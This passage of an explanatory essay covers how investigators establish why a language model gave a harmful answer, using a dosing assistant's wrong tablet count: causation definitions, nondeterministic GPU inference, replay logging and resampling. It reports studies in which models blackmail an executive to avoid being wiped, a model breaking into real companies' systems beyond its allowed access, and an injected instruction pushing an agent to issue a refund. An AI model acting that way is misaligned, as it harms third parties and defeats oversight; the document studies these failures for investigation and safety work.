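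- **Weak:** for some other value of $X$, $Y$ might have been different.
- **Strong:** for some other value of $X$, $Y$ would certainly have been different.

Beckers uses the weak version as the general definition of counterfactual dependence, arguing that a cause only has to offer the possibility of changing its effect. That is reasonable for a treatment that sometimes works, but the definition is far too easy to satisfy for a sampler that draws from the full list of tokens, because the softmax gives every token some probability. If the prompt had been different in any way, the assistant might have printed something other than "8". Under this definition, if the patient began the message with "Hello", the greeting was a cause of the "8". So was the absence of the instruction to be brief, although that instruction would have doubled the probability of "8".

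These causes, including the greeting, still count under the full definition of actual cause, which can add causes but can't remove any. Under that definition, $X = x$ caused $Y = y$ if $Y$ depends weakly on $X$ in either the original model or a suitably simplified one. Beckers needs the simplified models for cases like Suzy and Billy. If we drop the link between Billy's rock and the bottle, the equation allows the bottle either to break or to survive when Suzy's rock doesn't hit it. Without her throw, the bottle might then have survived, so her throw is a cause.

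Beckers designed the definition to help people learn the structure of a causal model. "The answer might have been different" would be informative to someone who didn't know whether the prompt affects the answer. But an investigator already knows that every token depends on the whole prompt, since that is how the software works.

The strong version has the opposite problem, because it counts a setting as a cause only if some alternative would have made "8" impossible. Greedy decoding, a top-p threshold of 0.95 or a ban on "8" would have done so. A temperature of 0.5 wouldn't, even though it makes "8" about fifty times less likely, and neither would rewording the prompt in a way that leaves "8" any chance at all.

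Beckers leaves a probabilistic definition of actual causation, which might offer a middle way, to future work. Such a definition would need more than the chance that "8" wouldn't have appeared, because that chance is high for almost any change when the token is rare. With fresh draws, it is 0.9996 for a temperature of 0.5, 0.985 for the instruction to double-check and 0.96 for the instruction to be brief. It would be 0.98 even for a rewording that had almost no effect on the probabilities. To see whether a change did anything, one has to compare its figure with 0.98, which amounts to comparing the probabilities of "8" with and without the change. That comparison is about general tendencies, so it brings back the problems with chance-raising.

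Fresh draws also produce an odd jump in the chance that the "8" stays. Suppose the causal model treats the list of probabilities as the token's only input. If a rewording leaves the list unchanged, the "8" is certain to stay, but if it changes one of the probabilities in the tenth decimal place, the chance falls to about 0.02. Neither Gumbel-max nor the end-to-end sampler has this jump when its noise stays fixed, because a tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes the token.

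Nondeterministic models make more sense for the patient than for the sampler. The sampler used particular numbers, which the software could in principle have saved, but nobody has a comparable record of why this patient took all eight tablets or why they caused harm. The choice of method hardly matters here. The chance of harm was 0.4 after reading "8" and 0.001 after reading "4". With fresh draws, the probability that the patient would have stayed well after reading "4" is therefore 0.999, and the bounds put it between 0.9975 and 1.

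## Can an investigator replay the output exactly?

Even if the clinic saved the prompt, the settings, the reply and the sampler's random numbers, an investigator who reruns the same model on a busy commercial service may not get "8" again. Each token depends on the model's probabilities as well as the random numbers, and a server may not compute exactly the same probabilities twice. The problem affects even greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

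### How other people's requests change the sums

Computers store the values inside a network as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example using a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,253.4, which the computer rounds to 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions.

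If a computer rounds each sum to three significant digits, the total of 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If one processor adds the first two numbers while another adds the last two, the partial sums are 1,000 and 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A network computes a huge number of sums for every token, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). The GPU software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for the amount of work. That amount varies because servers save time by processing several users' requests together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits its sum between two processors to keep both busy. When the batch contains four requests, each processor handles whole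 requests and adds each request's numbers in sequence. With the four numbers above, the total would be 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

Running a typical language model involves no operation in which the GPU adds results from parallel processors in the order they arrive. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common view that this unpredictable order is the main reason outputs differ between runs. It also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only one of those requests.

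Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *BlockLock*, where a model on an Nvidia H100 GPU produced different texts between runs even when it processed one request at a time. The variation stopped when they switched off one default software component. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces another exception to particular routines for unpacking compressed weights.

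### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the top token usually scores well above the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In the H100 test, which used greedy decoding, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step. This reversed the ranking of two tokens, and the texts then diverged. The difference of 0.125 is the smallest that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent for numbers of that size.

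Thinking Machines measured how much variation this can cause. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety must therefore have come from later near-ties. After the company replaced the routines whose results depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

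Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern with more varied prompts. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no consecutive matching tokens.

These changes can affect a system's actions as well as its wording. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries in which a model had to call a piece of software, and two of the calls changed depending on the batch. That rate, about 1%, is low for a chatbot but worrying for an agent that issues refunds or prescriptions.

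In the tablet case, greedy decoding is safe from this problem at the position of the dose, because the score of "4" is 3.88 higher than that of "8", or about 31 steps of 0.125. Sampling with Gumbel-max is less robust, because it picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability and noise, and two sums can be close even when the scores are not. In the patient's response, the sum for "8" was only 0.22 higher than the sum for "4". If a different batch had lowered the score of "8" by 0.125 and raised that of "4" by the same amount, the assistant would have printed "4" with the same noise values.

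The patient's draw was unusually close, but such flips would not be rare among the harmful replies. If the score of "8" fell by 0.125 and the noise stayed the same, about 12% of the patients who had read "8" would read something else.

The causal model of the token loop therefore needs another input:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}, B_i)$$

Here $B_i$ represents the batch conditions at position $i$. As before, $D_i$ is the list of probabilities and $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far. With $B_i$ in the model, a stranger's request that arrived at the same moment could be a but-for cause of the patient's injury, though blaming it would be as pointless as blaming the seed. An investigator who asks what would have happened at a lower temperature still has to hold $B_i$ fixed along with the noise, or use a system in which batch conditions don't affect the output.

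### What exact repetition costs

Such systems exist. The replacement routines in the Feynman experiment are batch-invariant, so they split each sum the same way however many requests the server is handling. They are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. When Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short replies with a small model on one GPU, the normal software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

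SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, adopted these routines the same month. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the average slowdown in deterministic mode was 34.35%, with most cases between 25% and 45%. In tests of 50 trials each, a single prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

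Later measurements of this approach are less encouraging. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, requiring a repeatable answer for just one of them cut the speed from 931 tokens a second to 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular serving program, cut throughput by up to 74%, so the same work could take almost four times as long. However, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes custom batch-invariant routines with "minimal performance overhead". The slowdown seems to depend heavily on how much engineering effort a company puts in.

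Several groups have looked for ways to avoid the slow routines:

- Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, then recheck them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back and continues from the last one that did. More than half of requests needed no correction, and only requests that require repeatability incur the cost.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch up to the same size with dummy entries. This produced 15–324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though it works badly when few people are using the server.
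- Qi and colleagues keep the batch size and the space reserved for each request constant. One version of their method added only 0.5–0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching.

The last figure comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The guarantee is stated for greedy decoding and covers only a fixed batch size on a fixed set-up. To extend it to sampling, Qi and colleagues point to a technique used by Zhao and colleagues that ties the random number generator's state to the request instead of its place in the batch. Without this, when one patient's reply finishes and another's moves into its place, the second reply could switch to different random numbers partway through.

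If the overhead is also this low for larger models, it is a weak reason not to make a dosing assistant repeatable. *Vosti* (2026), which presents a formally verified deterministic system, notes that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have added batch-invariant modes to production software. These modes are not yet routine, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta that requires fairly recent Nvidia GPUs.

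### What the large providers offer

A clinic that runs its own model can turn on a deterministic mode. If it rents a model from a large provider, the provider will at most let it set a random seed and try to reproduce the output, without guaranteeing an exact match.

OpenAI's interface for chat replies has a seed setting, still in beta, for repeating a result on a best-effort basis. Each response can also include a fingerprint, a code for the server configuration. OpenAI said in 2023 that outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. An investigator can use the fingerprint to detect configuration changes, but a match doesn't guarantee an exact replay. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company's newer interface lacks the setting and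 that the older one marks it as deprecated.

Microsoft offers a similar seed on its Azure service, but warns that allowing longer replies generally makes them less repeatable, as one would expect if every extra token is another opportunity for a near-tie. Google Cloud calls responses at temperature 0 "mostly deterministic". Anthropic tells developers moving to Claude Opus 5 that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models, and Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default.

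When a model reasons before it answers, an investigator also needs the reasoning to replay the output, because the answer's token probabilities depend on it. Claude Opus 5 returns empty reasoning blocks by default, and a developer who asks for their contents gets a summary.

With Claude Fable 5.2, the blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an outside investigator sends a stored conversation from another account, Anthropic's system removes the blocks and still answers. The replay would seem to have worked even though the model had received a different input. A developer can turn on a report of which blocks the system removed. By default, changing the instructions mid-conversation and then sending back the old reasoning causes an error, so in a long conversation the clinic could not test an added instruction to double-check doses while keeping the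 original reasoning.

Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2. This is a condition of using the model, not a legal duty to keep evidence. If a clinic's patient complains after six weeks, the company may no longer have the data.

### What to record

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports results identical to the last bit when the model, the inputs and a short list of conditions stayed the same. The conditions were the type of GPU, the software versions, the format of the compressed weights and the number of GPUs sharing the model. To replay a sampled reply, an investigator needs those and several other records:

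| Record | Why a replay needs it |
| --- | --- |
| All tokens, including instructions and hidden reasoning | Every token is input to the ones after it |
| Probabilities of the leading tokens at each position | They reveal a drift in the calculation before it changes a token |
| Generator states for this request | They allow the software to recompute the noise |
| Sampler code and settings | The same noise can select different tokens under different rules |
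| Exact model version and number format | A small change in the weights can break a near-tie |
| GPU type, number of GPUs and software versions | They affect the order of the sums |
| Batch conditions, or proof of a batch-invariant mode | They also affect the order of the sums |
| Results from any tools the model used | A database or website may have changed since |

Storing every token's probability would take as many numbers as storing every noise value. Storing only the 20 highest probabilities at each position, the most that OpenAI's interface returns, would take 10,000 numbers for a 500-token reply.

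Batch conditions are the hardest item for a busy service to record, since they can change at every token. Zhao and colleagues point out that the other requests affect only the shape of the calculation and that their contents never enter it. A log of how many requests the server was processing, how long they were and how it arranged them would therefore be enough, without exposing other patients' questions.

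Hardware is also a problem if the original type of GPU is no longer available. *Detent* (2026), which describes a faster batch-invariant system, mentions Hawkeye, a tool that replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. It also mentions EigenAI, which audits a model's outputs by rerunning the model.

### Record-and-replay debugging

Programmers have long dealt with software that fails once and then works when they investigate. A record-and-replay debugger saves every input that could differ between runs, such as the clock time or a network message. It then reruns the program with those inputs so that the failure recurs.

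*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adapts this method to agents built on language models. It treats each call to the model as an input that can't be reproduced, so the system records the model's output instead of recomputing it. The ordinary code around the model can then run again exactly. In the clinic's case, a replay would take the "8" from the log and rerun the steps after it, including any safety filter. This could show why the filter let the "8" through, without access to the model's weights or the random numbers.

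It can't show what the model would have produced at a temperature of 0.5. To find that out, the investigator has to replay the model itself, using the recorded generator states and batch conditions as inputs. This requires nearly everything in the table and usually the provider's cooperation.

Shah also reruns the model and reports how often its actions match the recorded ones, which is better than assuming that the replay is faithful. In Shah's tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. Qi and colleagues' H100 result shows that even this setup needs checking.

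Checking that the replay is exact matters most for counterfactuals. Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the original reply unchanged. If that gives "8" every time and the replay at a lower temperature gives "4", the temperature made the difference. If the unchanged replay sometimes gives "4" as well, a "4" at the lower temperature is little evidence that the temperature mattered.

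A replay should also use the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. If the assistant had ordered the tablets from a pharmacy, a live replay could order a second box. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with such side effects out of scope.

### Legal duties to keep evidence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets two relevant duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents. During an investigation, they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Both duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including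 Article 12.

Article 12 covers events and doesn't mention generator states or batch conditions, so a company could plausibly comply with it and still be unable to replay a reply. The rule against alterations may help more, because a routine update to the model or the serving software can make exact replay impossible even if the logs are complete.

### When only the text survives

Investigators will often have only a screenshot of the reply, with no generator states or batch log. The screenshot is enough to establish that the "8" harmed the patient, because that depends on what the patient read and did, not on how the software chose the token.

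If the same version of the model is still available, the investigator can feed it the prompt and the reply up to "The safe maximum per day is" and read the probabilities for the next token. Rounding might turn 0.02 into 0.018 or 0.023, which wouldn't change the earlier conclusion that a temperature of 0.5 would almost certainly have prevented this "8". If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the investigator can estimate them by running the model many times with fresh noise. Hidden reasoning makes both methods less reliable, because the missing text may have affected the probabilities.

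An investigator can't tell from the text whether the instruction to double-check doses would have saved this patient, whether another user's request affected the output, or whether the random number generator was faulty, since a working generator also produces an "8" one time in fifty. Even the provider's engineers may struggle to find out, as Anthropic's did with bugs they couldn't reproduce reliably. If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can no longer measure the 0.02 probability of an "8" and has to rely on a record made at the time, if there is one.

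## At which token or step was the outcome decided?

An investigator who has the text of a harmful reply and can still run the model can use resampling as well as reading the probability of "8" at the dose. They can cut the reply off at any earlier point, keep everything before the cut, and have the model write the rest a hundred times with fresh random sampling. The share of these reruns that end badly estimates how likely a bad outcome was at that point. Repeating this at later points shows where the risk rose.

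A same-noise counterfactual reuses the original random numbers to find the reply this patient would have got after some change. Resampling draws new numbers, so it can't answer that question, but it shows how likely each outcome still was when the model reached a given word. It works even if nobody saved the original numbers, and small rounding differences between servers hardly matter because they usually shift the probabilities only slightly.

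### Where the risk rises

Take a longer version of the tablet reply, in which the assistant shows its working. The medicine comes in 500 mg tablets and the daily limit is 2,000 mg, so the safe maximum is 4. The patient's reply gave the limit correctly but the tablet strength as 250 mg, and concluded that eight tablets were safe. The investigator reruns the model from four points:

| Text kept | Chance that the reply recommends eight |
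| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 2% |
| … up to "The daily limit is 2,000 mg" | 3% |
| … up to "and each tablet contains 250" | 85% |
| … up to "so the safe maximum per day is 8" | 100% |

After "250" the figure is 85% because some reruns correct the strength or give 4 anyway.

The jump to 85% also reveals how unlikely the draw of "250" was. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, the paper from which this line of work started, write the chance of an outcome before a token as an average of the chances after it:

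$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Here $p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and $o_{t,w}$ is the chance of the outcome once $w$ is in the text. If we treat "250" as one token with probability $p$ and ignore the few words before it, then $p \times 0.85$ can't exceed 0.03, so $p$ is at most about 0.035. The sampler drew a token that it would pick at most about one time in 28, and the other tokens at that position nearly always led to a safe answer.

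In this version, a wrong dose was already likely once the text contained "250", so the "8" was not an unlucky draw. Someone who looked only at the probabilities at the dose would conclude that the model usually gives this dangerous answer, but from the question alone it does so one time in fifty.

In every reply that ends by recommending eight, the probability of that outcome has to rise from 2% to 100% somewhere. In the short version of the reply, it did so at the dose. The jump therefore does not show that the model is especially weak at that position.

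A hundred reruns per point are more than enough to establish this jump, because the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 8% before "250" and from about 77% to 91% after it. Establishing that the first sentence raised the risk from 2% to 3% would take nearly 4,000 reruns at each point.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues call a token that changes the outcome in this way a forking token. To find out how common forking tokens are, they had GPT-3.5 answer about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to detect sudden shifts in them.

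One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model named Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but is five years older, and the continuations switched abruptly to her. In an arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model continued with an opening bracket or the word "by".

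The test found at least one sudden shift in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to a general-knowledge test, 7% of short stories and none of the answers to a coin-flipping puzzle. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often the sampler would complete an answer without drawing a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across the tasks. The coin puzzle averaged only 20%, even though the test found no shifts in the answers actually given. These rates come from GPT-3.5, a very old model, so they are weak evidence about current models.

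The 5% cut-off can make the method miss unlikely but harmful tokens when it is used to look for danger in advance. Starting from the usual answer, "4", it would never test "8", which has a probability of 0.02. An investigator who starts from the harmful reply avoids this problem. Uncertainty about the next token is also not enough to identify a fork. A model may give "a day" and "per day" equal probability, but the dose is the same either way.

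### Sentences that look like motives

Current models often write pages of reasoning before they act, which makes sentences more manageable units than tokens. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a well-known test scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 transcripts that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times from every sentence of the reasoning. Another model classified the results, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

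Simply redrawing a sentence in the transcripts and comparing the outcomes gave similar scores for every type of sentence, partly because a model that doesn't express an idea in one place often expresses it a little later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept redrawing until the idea stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Self-preservation was the easiest idea to remove, at about one to four attempts, even though it is natural to read sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" as the motive.

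They then compared the outcomes of the original sentence with those of reruns in which the idea never came back. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

$P$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes $a$ without the idea, and $Q$ gives them with the original sentence. For self-preservation, the result was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, 0.002 roughly corresponds to the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, scored higher.

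This is good evidence against treating a stated motive as the cause of an action. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because a goal could influence the network without appearing in the text, and the researchers don't claim to have ruled that out. Reruns in which an idea never returns are also a selected group that may differ from the others in further ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one sentence.

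The same researchers tested whether an investigator can write the replacement sentence by hand. They inserted sentences expressing doubts, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Some were handwritten, some came from other transcripts, and some the model had produced when resampled at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences changed it much more, and for some targets eliminated it. 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately around them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. A test that pastes in "Wait, check the tablet strength" may therefore understate the effect of a doubt the model produced itself, because a sentence that doesn't fit the model's reasoning may not affect what follows.

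*Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that sentences that plan or express uncertainty affect the final answer more, on average, than sentences that calculate or recall facts. In the tablet reply, however, a recalled fact, "250", decided the outcome.

### Why harmless early steps look like causes

An agent acts in several steps, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. Shah's Causal Agent Replay applies resampling to these steps. It keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model decide that step again, lets the agent run to the end, and compares the new outcomes with the original one.

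The difficulty is that running on to the end also redraws every later step. Applied to the parts of the tablet reply, the method gives:

| Part redrawn | Chance of "eight" afterwards | Fall from 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The daily limit is 2,000 mg" | 2% | 98 points |
| "250" | 3% | 97 points |
| "8" | 85% | 15 points |

The first sentence has the largest effect, even though it is true and harmless. Resampling it prevents harm to the patient only because the model then also resamples the tablet strength. Any step before the decisive one will appear equally responsible.

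Shah treats the outcome as decided at the latest step where resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to refund the money, issues the refund, and sends the customer a courteous message. Resampling the last two steps changes nothing, because they follow mechanically from the decision, so the rule correctly picks the decision.

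The rule works less well on the tablet reply. It picks the "8" because fifteen in a hundred reruns still escape there, although most of the damage came from "250". The result can also depend on how many reruns the investigator does. With ten instead of a hundred, there is about a one in five chance ($0.85^{10}$) that none escapes, and the rule would then pick "250". For a reply like this, it is better to credit each part with the rise it produced, which is 1 point for the first sentence, 82 for "250" and 15 for "8".

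Shah notes that isolating a step's own effect would require using the same random numbers in both versions of the run. Shah leaves this for later work because the texts soon diverge.

### Two steps that fail only together

Crediting each step with its own rise does not work when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tested this on a small simulated agent whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total, 0.91, implies that each of these steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, since $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$.

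Suppose a bad outcome requires mistakes at two steps, each with an independent chance of 0.3. The chance of a bad outcome is 0.09 before either step, 0.3 after the first mistake, and 1 after both. The earlier mistake therefore gets credit for a rise of 0.21 and the later one for 0.70, although they are equally necessary and equally likely. Redrawing one step at a time and regenerating everything after it is no better. Redrawing the earlier step lowers the chance by 0.91 and redrawing the later one lowers it by 0.70. These reductions add up to 1.61, far more than the total rise of 0.91.

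The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the effect of order by averaging over all the orders in which the steps could be added. With two steps it is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the chance of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ stay as they actually were and the model redraws the rest. This gives ½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.455 for each step. Shah's program, which estimates the values from random orders, returned 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. The sum was 0.909. Passing a test with a known answer is the least one should ask of such a program, but three simulated steps are a long way from a real agent.

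Suppose the clinic adds a second model call that checks each dose and misses one error in ten. A patient then reads "8" only if the reply is wrong (0.02) and the check misses it (0.1). When both happen, the formula assigns 0.54 to the reply and 0.46 to the check, even though the check was five times as likely to fail.

The simulation doesn't show a weakness in the calculation, which sometimes redraws an earlier step but keeps a later one unchanged, so the agent might refuse a refund and then confirm it. The model would never have written such a confirmation in that position, and Macar and colleagues found this kind of edit unreliable.

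### Cliffs and slopes

Looking for the decisive step assumes that there is one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked this on agents that fix bugs in real software. They reconstructed the state of the computer at many points in a failed run, restarted the agent from each, and recorded how often it succeeded. On a failed run the chance of success starts at the agent's usual rate for the task and ends at zero, so each step's share of the loss is

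$$\rho_t = \frac{V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)}{V(h_0)}$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the chance of success after $t$ steps. The shares add up to 1, and a negative share marks a partial recovery.

For the main agent, only 17 of 47 failed runs had a cliff, meaning that a single drop in the chance of success made up at least half of the losses. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over many steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. It often came at an unremarkable step, such as reading a file, after which the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. The exact step was hard to identify, and in simulated repeats of the whole procedure, the estimate identified the right one only 28% of the time.

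Shen and colleagues get a firmer result for the "point of no return", the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence. They found one in all 47 runs. An investigator may likewise have to settle for identifying one point where the reply was still likely to be safe and a later point where it was almost certain to be harmful, without being able to reliably say where between them the outcome was decided.

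Macar and colleagues also saw erosion in reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and chose reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the questions and had the model continue from increasingly long portions of that reasoning. Across 40 questions, the share of reruns that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portions grew, with no single sentence responsible. If a misleading line in the clinic's instructions had biased the dosing reply in this way, a search for one unlucky token would reveal nothing useful.

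Asking a person or a model to read the transcript and point to the mistake takes far less work than resampling, but the two methods often identify different steps. Four OpenAI models gave 188 answers about the 47 failed runs, and only seven named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. At about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the chance of success didn't fall. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of those ten, but five of the ten steps tested from that person's answers also showed no drop.

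Another option that takes little compute is to correct a step instead of redrawing it. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a model for three corrected versions of each step and count the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This repaired 42.7% of failed runs across four benchmarks. However, the model that writes the corrections is told that the run failed, so a successful correction shows that a better step was possible, but not how likely the agent was to take one.

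### Resampling in a real inquiry

In September 2026, Anthropic published an inquiry into incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One internal research model attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

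The model's decision to stop may have been luck, as the patient's "8" was, rather than a sign that it behaves well once it understands the situation. When Anthropic reran it from that point, for up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic adds that a low rate over a short stretch doesn't mean the model would have continued forever. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

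The investigators also edited the text before rerunning it. The model never stopped when the company name was fictitious, but always stopped when a sentence inserted in its reasoning asserted that the company was real. A neutral sentence in the same place raised the stopping rate to 14%, so interrupting the model to insert text had some effect, but much too little to explain a rise to 100%.

### Cost, judges and tools

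Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens to analyse one text, and Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns for each failed run. Rerunning a 500-token reply 100 times from each position would take 50,000 reruns and about 12.5 million tokens. If the risk rises in a single jump, the investigator can repeatedly halve the text, testing the midpoint each time to see which half contains the jump. This requires testing only about nine positions, or about 900 reruns, but it can't identify a single deciding token if the risk rises gradually.

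When there are thousands of reruns, another model usually judges which ones are harmful, and its mistakes matter most where harm is rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies would turn a true harm rate of 2% into about 4%, but would barely change a rate of 85%. Shah prefers fixed rules to a judging model wherever possible, and for the tablets, searching each reply for the recommended number would probably be enough. Anthropic, which relied heavily on models as graders, trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

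Exact replay can reuse the recorded tool results, but a resampled agent may take a new action that has no recorded result. Letting it act for real a hundred times could issue a hundred refunds. Shen and colleagues instead ran their agents in copies of the original computer with no network connection. Even so, they could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because some programs print different values each time. Anthropic had another Claude model make up the tools' responses, and warns that these can't perfectly reproduce the original setting. It also points out that restarting a run partway through leaves the earlier misconduct in the text, which may encourage more of it.

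An outside investigator may be unable to do any of this. According to The Decoder, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, says independent investigators need to be able to run every model involved and see complete transcripts or environments. The clinic's patient would have to persuade the provider to restart its model from the middle of a reply, with any hidden reasoning included.

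## What does one harmful output say about the failure rate?

An investigator who knows where a reply went wrong still doesn't know how often such replies occur. Multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens doesn't give that rate, because the product is the probability of that exact text. If a reply has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the product is $0.7^{200}$, or about $10^{-31}$. The provider could truthfully say that the output was almost impossible, but every harmless reply made of such tokens is just as improbable, and the assistant produces such replies routinely.

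A failure rate needs two definitions that the text can't supply: which outputs count as failures, and which inputs the rate covers.

### Which outputs count

In the tablet case, the natural class is every reply that recommends more than four tablets, whatever its wording. The probability of such a reply to the patient's question is 0.02. Counting all wrong numbers would add the harmless "2" and raise the figure to 0.03. Counting only the exact reply the patient received would make the figure for a long reply extremely small, although the danger to patients is the same. The investigator should choose the class by the harm it can do, and should do so before counting, because someone who chooses it after reading the reply can get almost any rate they like.

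*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives an idea of how much the definition of failure matters. The study sent 90 safety-related prompts to several models, 100 times each at temperature 0, and had another model label the responses. If only harmful content counts as a failure, Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 4.25 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The ratio rises to 11.37 if responses that don't clearly refuse a harmful request also count. It falls to 2.49 if gibberish counts as well, because 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses were gibberish and practically none of Gemma's were.

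Broadwater also found that the two models scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989, when each prompt ran only three times, and concluded that a few runs can hide large differences. They can for a single prompt, but extra runs make an average over 90 prompts less noisy without pushing it in one direction. Applying the same scoring to Gemma's labels from the 100-run test gives about 0.88, so most of the gap from 0.978 probably has another source, such as the grading.

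### Which inputs count

The figure of 0.02 applies to one question under one set of instructions. A regulator may want the rate for all questions about this medicine, and the provider may want it for everything users send.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, then estimated how often other models would comply. The rewrites generally kept the meaning, but some changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst of its 25 rewrites, so this is not a typical change. Still, an investigator should test several versions of the patient's question before making claims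 about similar questions.

### One overall rate, two kinds of risk

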